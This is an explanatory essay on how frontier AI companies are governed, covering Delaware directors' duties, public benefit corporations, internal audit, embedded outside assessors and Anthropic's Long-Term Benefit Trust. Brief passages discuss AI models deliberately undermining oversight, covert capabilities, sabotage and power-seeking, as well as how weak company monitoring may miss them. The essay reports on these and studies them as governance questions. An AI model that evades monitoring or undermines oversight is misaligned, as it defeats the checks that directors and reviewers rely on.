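# Corporate governance of AI companies as a subject for AI governance research

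## What corporate governance is, and why AI governance researchers are advised to study it

Corporate governance is the set of rules, bodies and procedures through which people direct a company and hold its leaders to account. It determines who sits on the board, what directors must learn before they make decisions, who can dismiss the chief executive, and how a problem found by an engineer gets reported to someone with the power to act. AI governance researchers, who study how societies might steer AI, are interested in corporate governance because so much now depends on a few frontier AI companies, the ones that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Within the limits of the law, these companies' managers and directors decide when to train a model, which tests it must pass and when to release it.

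The literature is young. Cihon, Schuett and Baum knew of no earlier survey of the subject when they wrote *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021). They use "corporate governance" broadly, to mean the ways in which people manage, operate, regulate and finance corporations, so it involves journalists, competitors and governments as well as managers, workers and investors. Other work focuses on bodies within or above a company that could check its leaders, such as an internal audit team that reports to the board, the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors, and the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

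What any such body can achieve depends first on the law that binds directors. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware companies, so that is mostly Delaware law.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

A board of directors oversees a company and can appoint and dismiss its chief executive. According to the State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way*, the board also sets and supervises long-term strategy, and only some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent.

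Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care, to the company and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit, never their own. It also forbids them to break the law for profit and requires a good-faith effort to have compliance policies and monitor whether senior managers follow them. The duty of care concerns how directors make decisions, and it requires them to get the information that matters and read critically what management gives them. Courts look for gross negligence before finding a breach of care, and a company's charter may spare directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones.

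Courts also apply a presumption in the directors' favour, called the business judgement rule. Suppose a board holds back a new AI model for six months because of a safety concern, the company loses customers to a rival, and a stockholder sues. The judge will ask whether most of the directors had a conflicting interest, whether they informed themselves, and whether they acted in good faith, but not whether the delay was wise. If the judge finds no problem on those points, the stockholder loses. The same rule protects a board that properly considers the safety concern and releases the model anyway, so Delaware law allows caution without requiring it.

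In *Back to Basics*, Will (2026), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, explains the reason for such restraint: directors would stop taking risks if they faced a lawsuit over every one that failed. She is equally firm that directors of an ordinary company work to create long-term value for stockholders, and that the interests of employees, customers or the environment can be "a means, but not an end". So the reason a board gives for its decision can matter. Directors are on safe ground if they delay a model because an accident would ruin the company's reputation, but not, at least in an ordinary corporation, if they announce that they are knowingly sacrificing stockholder value for the good of humanity.

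A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director's decision about that balance satisfies her duties if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. A PBC's board can therefore say openly that it gave up revenue for safety.

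The people the purpose is meant to serve have no matching right. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders who meet an ownership threshold can sue over the balance directors strike. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, alone or together. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

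The two thresholds are equal at a market value of $100 million, and the gap between them widens as the company grows beyond that. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, stockholders would need to hold shares worth about $2 billion between them before they could sue. If the same company were listed, they would need only $2 million, or 0.002% of its value. Going public would therefore allow many more stockholders to sue, but it wouldn't extend that right to anyone else, and courts would still apply the lenient test for directors' decisions.

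Will's defence of the ordinary rule is also an objection to this form of company. She argues that a board that can justify any decision by pointing to one or another competing interest "becomes accountable to no one". She was speaking of ordinary corporations, but the worry is stronger where the law instructs directors to balance competing interests. The PBC form permits directors to put a public purpose first, but almost nobody has the means to make them do it. The remaining check is the power to choose and remove the directors, which is why the unusual arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI attract so much interest.

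In *Corporate Law IS AI Law*, Gadinis (2026) argues that corporate law already is AI law because the most consequential decisions about AI are made inside corporations. But he finds that it mostly sets limits. The corporate form gives people discretion without directing how they use it, and the duty of oversight requires attention without prescribing conclusions, so the substance has to come from the rules companies write for themselves.

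### The case for studying companies from the inside

Barnard and Robertson's *AI governance and strategy*, a list of research agendas, gives three arguments for studying the corporate governance of AI companies. First, frontier AI companies understand their own operations better than any regulator does and have more resources. Second, senior managers see only a fraction of what goes on below them, so warnings need a channel to reach them. Third, well-intentioned individuals do not reliably make an organisation behave well, so somebody has to design procedures that let people act on their good intentions.

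Advocates of internal governance present it as a complement to regulation, and their arguments do not make it a substitute. A regulator that relies on a company's own reports needs some reason to believe them, and a sound internal process provides one. The arguments are plausible, but they are about large organisations in general. They show that information gets lost inside companies, but not that a committee or a reporting line recovers it.

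The open questions follow the path that a risk takes through a company, and fall into five areas:

- Risk assessment: how to list what could go wrong, estimate likelihood and severity, and judge how much danger remains once the existing controls have done their work.
- Incident reporting: what counts as an incident or a near miss, how to measure harm to society as well as to the firm, and which events should trigger the recall of a model or a call to a regulator.
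- Committees: how to give a risk, audit or ethics committee enough knowledge to challenge management and enough power for the challenge to matter.
- Risk awareness: how to get staff to treat controls as part of the job, since a scheme can look complete on paper while employees regard it as box-ticking.
- Senior roles: which executive answers for which danger. British financial regulation offers a model here, the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals answerable for their part of the business.

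GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, has published lists that overlap with these. In *AI Governance Research Ideas (2024)*, Anderljung and von Knebel collected 78 questions, four of them under corporate governance: how much companies invest in safety compared with one another, protection for whistleblowers, how companies detect and monitor incidents, and norms for publishing research. An earlier GovAI list, *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, already included the question of how corporate self-governance relates to government intervention. Academic lawyers have since taken up the subject too. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) examines the unusual structures of AI start-ups after OpenAI's board removed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman.

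These questions call for different skills. Some are legal questions about what directors are allowed to do, some are design questions about how to build a body that works, and others are historical or statistical questions about whether such bodies have ever made a difference.

### What directors may promise: the Windfall Clause

Barnard and Robertson ask whether shareholders would sue an AI company that chose safety over profit, and whether the threat of a suit, or just a sense of duty to shareholders, would change what the company does. Under Delaware law, a suit against a board without conflicts of interest would probably fail in most cases, and the case would be weaker still against a public benefit corporation (PBC). It is harder to tell whether the threat or the sense of duty would change the company's behavior, because directors may be more timid than the law requires. Only evidence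 about how boards deliberate could settle that.

The best-known proposal to test the limits is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), developed with colleagues. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) defines it as a firm's advance commitment to donate a significant share of any extremely large profits, meaning profits it could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative advances in AI. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harms from the technology that generated the profits.

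The pledge is inexpensive largely because the company makes it before knowing whether the windfall will come. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company puts the chance of such a windfall at one in a thousand, expects $500 billion if it comes, and pledges a tenth. It would owe $50 billion if the windfall came, but the expected cost when it signs is $50 million.

That affects whether directors may sign the clause. O'Keefe and his co-authors analysed its legality, and the Delaware cases that Will cites indicate what a board would need to show. Directors may consider other groups' interests if doing so brings the stockholders "rationally related benefits". A board could argue that the pledge buys goodwill with governments, customers and scarce researchers, and that this goodwill is worth $50 million today. The business judgement rule would then discourage a court from second-guessing that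 valuation. The same argument would be far harder to make if the directors waited until the windfall looked likely, because they would then be proposing to give away $50 billion. A PBC's directors could rely on the public benefit directly.

The pledge will be hardest to enforce when it falls due, because that is when the company has most reason to escape it. Its value therefore depends on who could enforce it, and in which country. A follow-up project, *New Sequence*, set out to examine the clause in key jurisdictions to help lawyers outside the United States, but its author shelved the work in 2023 because of other research demands. O'Keefe and his colleagues had offered the clause to stimulate debate and said it was not a "bullet-proof solution".

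O'Keefe has written little else on how companies govern themselves. In *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (2021), he considers an agreement among AI engineers not to build unsafe systems. Competition law treats some agreements between rivals as illegal without examining their effects. O'Keefe argues that this one might escape that treatment if a professional body issued it, if it did not directly affect prices or output, and if it corrected a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge an engineer's work. Courts would then weigh its harms against its benefits. He calls this only a "colorable argument" and does not predict that courts would uphold the agreement. The paper is also more about relations between engineers and firms across an industry than about how any one company is run.

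O'Keefe's later work is mostly on other subjects. His GovAI profile features two papers, one on computing power and one on the regulation of frontier models. The recent publications on his LawAI page deal largely with AI in government, AI systems that obey the law, and the monitoring of AI. The closest to corporate governance is a February 2026 article on third-party checks, which LawAI lists as "Frontier AI Auditing". Beyond the Windfall Clause, he offers little developed legal theory of how far an AI company's directors may put a public purpose above profit.

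### How to build a body that can say no: ethics boards

Researchers who study design assume that directors are free to create some check on management, and ask what it should look like. The usual example is an ethics board, a panel that reviews a company's decisions and advises on them or, in stronger versions, can block them. Jonas Schuett and colleagues wrote a paper on how to design one, and Barnard and Robertson say that its funding and legal structure seem to be important questions.

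Two cases in Cihon, Schuett and Baum show why. The ethics board of Axon, a company that sells technology to police forces, advised against supplying them with facial recognition, and management took the advice. Google disbanded its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council soon after launch, amid an outcry over its membership, before the council could advise on much. Both panels drew on outside advisers. Management can usually dissolve an outside panel or cut its budget. A committee of the board of directors is more secure, since it can exercise the board's authority over executives.

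Choosing the members of an oversight body involves a trade-off under any legal form. Employees understand the company's models and know which documents to ask for, but management controls their pay and promotion. Outsiders can speak freely but may not know what to ask. Whoever designs the body can include both, require certain technical skills, and pay members in a way that does not reward silence. The designer must also decide how often the body meets, whether its powers cover training a model or only releasing it, and at what stage it sees plans, since a committee that first hears of a model in the week of its launch can do little except approve it or cause a crisis.

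### Whether such bodies have prevented harm

Barnard and Robertson find these design questions important but say they would be more interested in cases where an ethics board plausibly prevented harm that would otherwise have happened. It is hard to show that the harm would otherwise have happened. Axon is the obvious candidate, but the fact that it followed its board's advice does not prove that the advice changed the outcome. Other pressures can produce the same decision, as when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all stopped selling facial recognition to police in 2020, amid protests over the killing of George Floyd. To credit Axon's board, a researcher would need to know what Axon's managers intended before the board gave its advice.

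Other kinds of internal pressure have had mixed results. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US Defense Department program to classify drone video, and Google announced that it would leave the project. About 6,000 Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop using AI for oil extraction, but Amazon continued despite the larger number of signatures.

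Investors formally hold the ultimate power because they can replace the board, but they rarely manage to do so. Cihon, Schuett and Baum cite 205 activist campaigns across all industries in 2019, which won a total of 76 board seats. At Alphabet, Google's parent, the founders hold most of the votes but not most of the shares, and a proposal for a board committee on societal risk failed partly because they did not support it. It is unclear how much influence investors have over frontier AI companies. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* predicts that this influence will vary by company, by type of decision and over time.

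The public record is also biased. Project Maven became a case study because somebody leaked it. People at AI companies told Cihon, Schuett and Baum that workers commonly raise ethical concerns in project meetings, but almost none of this becomes public. The record would also omit a committee that quietly stopped or approved a bad release.

### What an outsider can usefully do

Because this information is scarce, newcomers should choose one narrow topic, learn it thoroughly and write about it as they go. In a field this small, six months may be enough to add something new. When they approach companies, they should bring a concrete request. Leading developers are often willing to adopt measures that do not interfere with their core research, but they lack someone to do the work. A proposal for a quarterly report to the board on near misses, with the form already drafted and an employee who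 has agreed to run it, is much more likely to succeed than telling a company to care more about safety, which achieves little.

This advice comes from experience, not systematic evidence, and it carries a warning that people outside these companies seldom know enough about their inner workings to make a specific proposal. The PBC statute provides one exception. At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards by which it measures progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of its success. The statute doesn't require the company to show this statement to anyone else, but the company's certificate or bylaws can require publication. An outsider could draft such a bylaw without knowing how the company works internally, and if the company adopted it, outside researchers would regularly get an account of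 how the board understands the company's purpose.

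## Internal audit: Jonas Schuett's proposal and how it has been developed

An internal audit team checks how well a company manages its risks and reports its findings to the board of directors, not to senior managers. Such teams are standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that frontier AI companies should have them too. He wrote the paper at GovAI and later revised it for the journal *Risk Analysis*.

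The term can also be used more loosely for any audit that a company's own staff carry out. Engineers who test their own model for dangerous abilities are doing an internal audit in that sense, but they answer to the managers who want to release the model. Schuett means a team whose fixed task is to give the board assurance, which is an evidence-backed judgement about whether the company's controls work. The reporting line matters most to his argument because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they seem to want to hear. An internal audit team gives the board a source of information that does not depend on those executives.

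### The Three Lines Model, with an example

Many companies place internal audit within the Three Lines Model, a scheme from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is the specialists who support, monitor and challenge them, and the third is internal audit.

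Suppose a company is preparing to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The company's safety framework allows the release only if the safeguards would stop criminals from using the model to attack targets such as hospitals. The research and product teams test the safeguards and conclude that the model is ready. The risk team, which is the second line, objects that the testers spent only an hour trying to get past each safeguard. The researchers test for another week and strengthen a filter, and the chief risk officer tells the board that the remaining risk is low.

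Internal auditors examine how the company reached its conclusion, but they do not test the model again or vote on its release. They interview the testers, compare dates in the records, and discover that the researchers trained the model for another three weeks after the last test, although the framework requires a new test after any further training. The chief audit executive, who heads the team, reports this to the board's audit committee. The directors now know that management considers the risk low, but that the evidence comes from an older version of the model. They can question the chief executive about this before they make the decision.

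Directors who receive separate reports from security certifiers, compliance staff and outside testers can suffer from what auditors call assurance fatigue, and may not notice that nobody has checked something important. In Schuett's example, a board believes its company's safety framework is effective but doesn't know that the company never put parts of it into practice. He therefore wants internal audit to coordinate these checks as well as carry out its own.

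### Schuett's case for the function

Schuett lists five problems in governing frontier AI. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers struggle to prevent a released model from doing harm, because users find ways around its safeguards. Models also spread quickly, as other developers reproduce them, companies publish them or thieves steal them. The risks are hard to assess, since there are few precedents and the methods are immature. Finally, AI companies did not seem to follow ordinary practice in managing risk. Schuett found no sign in public information that they had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team.

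The first benefit Schuett claims is that auditors can catch a company that relies on a weak test or ignores its own rules. They still cannot make a model's abilities predictable or its safeguards unbreakable. A developer may never test for some abilities, and test results may not hold outside the laboratory. The people who interpret the results often built the model and want to release it. Auditors could find out which tests other companies run, sit in on meetings where staff interpret results, and hire outsiders to attempt a break-in. They could also check whether the company keeps its promise to pause if its safeguards prove inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate.

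The second benefit is a better-informed board. Schuett points to OpenAI in 2023, where the directors who dismissed Sam Altman reportedly felt he had withheld important information. Schuett admits it is difficult to tell what internal audit would have changed. An auditor who examines risk controls would not necessarily learn what a chief executive has told individual directors, so the case is better evidence that an ill-informed board is a problem than that auditors would have kept the board informed.

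Third, internal audit could take reports from whistleblowers. For example, an engineer may believe that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead threatens to fire her if she speaks up. She could go to the internal auditors, who do not work for the research lead and can take the matter to the board. Because they are part of the company, she can show them confidential material without leaking it. Schuett acknowledges that handling such reports is not a typical task for internal auditors.

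He also sets out three limits. One is that internal audit slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws that would have taken further weeks or months to fix. He argues that such delays can be in the company's interest, and cites the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The Bard example shows only that a rushed launch can be expensive, since we don't know whether an audit would have caught the mistakes.

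Senior managers can also capture the auditors by informally influencing a team that is independent on paper. Schuett therefore wants outside checks as well, such as external auditors and ethics boards. Finally, the results depend on the auditors' skill and willingness to find fault. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and there is no established method for auditing a frontier developer. Schuett suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing.

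A company might also set up a team mainly for show. Schuett expects the first developer with an internal audit function to get most of the good publicity. But he also notes a worry in the literature on external audit that being seen to be audited can matter more to an organisation than what the audit finds.

### How good the evidence is

Schuett and his colleagues had already surveyed experts about the idea in 2023. They asked 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what developers should do, including one on internal audit. Fifty-one people replied, and on average they agreed with each statement. The survey therefore shows favourable opinion among those who chose to answer, but gives a company little help in deciding which of the 50 practices to adopt first.

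The evidence on internal audit's effects comes from other industries. Among the studies Schuett cites, Jiang, Messier and Wood (2020) linked internal audit to better financial performance, and Carcello and colleagues (2020) linked it to a decline in perceived risk. Others linked it to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. Many of these findings are only associations, which may arise because well-run companies both hire good auditors and make more money. Perceived risk is also a weak measure of actual risk, since an audit could reassure managers without making anything safer.

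Nobody has measured the effect at an AI company, because no frontier developer seemed to have such a team when Schuett wrote. Even once one does, success will be harder to measure than in accounting, where fraud is common enough to count, because an AI catastrophe would be rare. A study would need an earlier sign that the auditors were useful, such as how many serious faults they found that nobody else had reported, and how many of those the company fixed.

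### How a company could build one

Schuett left open how a developer should set up the function and what it would do from day to day. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) address these questions in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They consider four choices: what the auditors examine, who employs them, how often they conduct audits and what information they may see.

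Auditors can work at three levels. At the model level, they check whether tests for dangerous abilities are sound and whether filters block harmful answers. At the level of the system around the model, they examine access controls, monitoring, incident response and the protection of the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it). At the governance level, they examine who makes decisions and how warnings reach those people.

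Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, disrupt releases the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, but they can miss technical problems. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident-response policies but left known software flaws unpatched. Attackers exploited those flaws in 2017. In the example of the model release, a governance audit might have confirmed that the right people approved the release but missed the three weeks of extra training.

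Choosing between employees and outsiders for internal audit involves the same trade-off between knowledge and independence as it does for an ethics board, but secrecy matters more. An outside firm can start sooner than a new in-house team, though it needs access to sensitive material. A company can change the arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed.

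Audits are harder to time in AI than in other industries. Companies elsewhere typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but frontier developers have been releasing major models about every 110 days, so a company that audits annually would release about three models between audits. Gomez and colleagues consider annual audits adequate for governance and suggest more frequent ones for the riskiest areas, especially after an incident or an unexpected gain in a model's abilities. They also recommend rapid reviews for urgent problems, but these take six to eight weeks, close to half the time between releases.

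The trade-off between access and security affects all the other choices. An auditor who sees only policies can confirm that rules exist, but to find out whether people follow them, she needs to interview staff and see incident records, test results, logs and sometimes code. Each additional person with that access increases the risk of a leak. Companies can reduce this risk by granting access in tiers, having auditors work in a secure room, or limiting how long they have access and how much they can retrieve.

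They can also show the most sensitive material only to the chief audit executive, while outside specialists work from her answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, took a similar approach when reviewing Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. It relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed set of assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying sensitive evidence. This protects secrets, but the reviewer's conclusion is only as reliable as the company's answers.

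### What the rules require

Schuett does not want to rely on companies to adopt internal audit voluntarily, and thinks regulation may eventually have to require it. The European Union has gone part of the way with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that many frontier developers have signed. Commitment 8 covers responsibility for large-scale risks. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must decide and document who assesses whether their processes for identifying, reducing and monitoring these risks are adequate. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can choose how to organise this work and whether employees or outsiders do it. This matters because Schuett's argument depends on the auditors' independence from management.

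Stock exchanges can also require companies to have an internal audit function. The New York Stock Exchange does so for its listed companies, while Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, the company has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, so the listing alone would probably not force it to create an internal audit team. The filing also describes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors but not from the requirement for an independent audit committee. Even a compulsory internal audit team might concentrate on the accounts, since internal audit has traditionally focused heavily on finance.

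### Outside assessors inside the company

AI companies have recently begun to give outside assessors much more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive access like that of employees. The six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) states that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

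OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

These external assessors report to the public, whereas an internal auditor reports to the board in confidence and can show directors everything she finds. The company therefore has a reason to control how much of their evidence the assessors publish. METR's reviews of Anthropic show what such assessors can achieve, and how much an outside reader may have to accept without seeing the evidence.

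Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger of catastrophe from the company's own models, including from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, says the most important claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. If that is right, the fact that Anthropic has not observed severe misalignment is evidence that there is none. Much of the remaining argument also depends on this claim.

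In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

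They reached these conclusions using only the internal version of the report, without the new access. Anthropic had the right to veto their critical review or redact any part of it, and did neither. One case is not enough to tell how it would treat a more damaging review.

METR had much more access for its next assessments, which it published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI systems will speed up research more than people can manage. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the February report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion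 that this kind of risk was very low.

The greater access came with heavy redaction. METR shared its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, but readers cannot judge that evidence for themselves.

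Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued against this kind of reliance on trust. Cotra, who works with METR, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" safety claims, because the science is immature and the claims are too vague to check. She wants assessors to publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell good assessors from lenient ones. Her objection applies to internal audit too, since an auditor needs a standard to audit against. But even without settled science, an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it had promised, and whether it ran them on the model it released.

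In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the arrangement altogether, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules on accountants' independence would probably disqualify it. METR has since partly answered him by criticising Anthropic's reasoning in published reviews. But neither METR nor internal auditors can delay a release, though internal auditors report to a board that can. Unless a regulator or a stock exchange requires internal audit, a company can close its audit team as easily as it can end an outside assessor's access.

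## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Internal auditors can tell a board what is wrong, but only the directors can act on it, so it matters a great deal who chooses the directors. Stockholders choose them in an ordinary company. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, has the right to choose most of them.

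### The design announced in 2023

When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it called the arrangement an experiment and not yet an example for others to copy. Anthropic saw a gap in the law on public benefit corporations (PBCs), which lets directors put the public benefit first but makes them answerable only to stockholders. It therefore created the Trust to hold a special class of stock, Class T, which pays no dividends but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors.

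The Trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), trustees now appoint new members by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and they serve one-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely.

The Trust's right to elect directors grew in stages. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter 2026) gives the timetable from the company's charter. At first the Trust could elect one of five directors. It would get a second in May 2026, or earlier if Anthropic raised $5 billion, and a third in May 2027, or earlier if it raised $6 billion. Anthropic raised these amounts well before those dates, and it raised $30 billion in February 2026 alone. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust has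 had the right to fill four of them since February 2026.

The charter that Fried and Reiter examined also limits adding board seats to dilute the Trust's majority. Adding seats requires the Trust's consent unless the Trust elects at least half of the new ones, which preserves its majority. For example, if the board grew from seven to nine seats without that consent, the Trust would elect at least five directors.

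The trustees' powers are otherwise modest. They receive a few days' notice of certain major transactions but cannot veto a merger. They must ensure that Anthropic responsibly strikes the balance that the law requires of every PBC, but the Trust's purpose does not require them to put safety first. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

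The most disputed part of the design is what Anthropic calls a "failsafe", under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said it included this because people rarely get such a structure right the first time. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power, because the stakes would be higher and there would be less need to experiment. Anthropic did not announce the percentages.

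### The share classes and the November listing

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking stockholders to approve a special class of shares for its founders. The company's share filing of 26 October lists five classes of common stock and describes its structure as "novel".

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
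| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
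| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Electing the directors whom the Trust does not choose is a general matter, so the founders can fill those three seats on their own. Their share of the vote is much larger than their share of the equity. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company. Each founder therefore owns roughly 1.4% of the company, and the seven together own about 10%. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote.

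The founders' Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. Class T has no similar end condition. Until Class F lapses, a majority of the founders must agree on how to use it. If they cannot, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The balance between founders and trustees had not changed since the October filing. Zinner reports from the final prospectus that the founders' share carries 50.1% of the general vote and that the Trust selects four of the seven directors. But he adds that one of those four seats requires further approval. Without it, the Trust could fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

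It is harder to establish who can override the Trust. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) examined the charter Anthropic adopted in September and found no clause that let other stockholders overrule the trustees. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) also found that changing the structure would take substantial agreement from several parties.

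If Mowshowitz is right, control of the override has shifted. In 2023 it looked like a protection for investors. Now Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, have no general votes, and the Class A holders together have less than half of the votes. That would leave the company's leaders and employees best placed to remove the Trust's powers.

### If the Trust's directors wanted to delay a release

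Suppose Anthropic's managers plan to release a model in March, but the four directors elected by the Trust want three more months of safety tests. The founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, object.

The trustees cannot order the delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. The directors have to act, but management may not bring the decision to them. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to leave such a decision to the board. Still, the directors can insist on a vote because they can dismiss the chief executive.

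If all four vote together, they win four to three. If one of their seats is empty, the vote is tied three to three. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive could break a tie, so Amodei could let the release go ahead.

If the delay passes, the founders can use their 50.1% to replace the other three directors, but the delay would stand because Class F does not let them remove the Trust's four. They can appeal to the trustees, who may support their directors or replace them with people willing to release the model. If Amodei released the model anyway, the board majority could dismiss him. A stockholder could sue over the delay but would probably lose, because the law gives a PBC's directors so much discretion.

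As a last resort, the founders could try to override the Trust, but on Mowshowitz's reading they would need the employees' support. It is hard to predict which side the employees would take. They might share the directors' concern about the model, but many own stock that could lose value if the release were delayed. A vote to override the Trust would also take time to organise, and a three-month delay might end before the vote took place. The Trust is therefore probably better able to delay one release than to hold the company back for years against the wishes of its founders and staff.

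Financial obligations could influence the directors before anyone votes. Zinner counts about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the year from 30 September, and some suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing. He has no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. But directors considering whether to delay the release of a finished model would know that Anthropic must keep paying its bills while the model earns no revenue.

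### Whom the Trust has appointed

Public accounts agree on three people the Trust has appointed to Anthropic's board. Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, joined in about 2024 and resigned in May 2026. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, was still a director in October. The Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026.

The accounts conflict over who chose Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, as a director. Fried and Reiter list him among the directors elected by common stockholders as of April, and place Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, in the Trust's fourth seat. loops lists Amodei among the stockholders' directors and infers by elimination that the Trust chose Liddell, although Anthropic's announcement of his appointment did not mention the Trust. If Fried and Reiter are right, one of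 the four directors meant to check management was a senior manager, and the founders in the example could have won the vote without any vacancy.

On either account, the Trust had filled all four of its seats once it appointed Narasimhan in April, but one became vacant when Kreps resigned in May. The Trust had not replaced him by early October. So for most of the months before the listing, it was entitled to appoint a majority of the board but had one of its seats empty.

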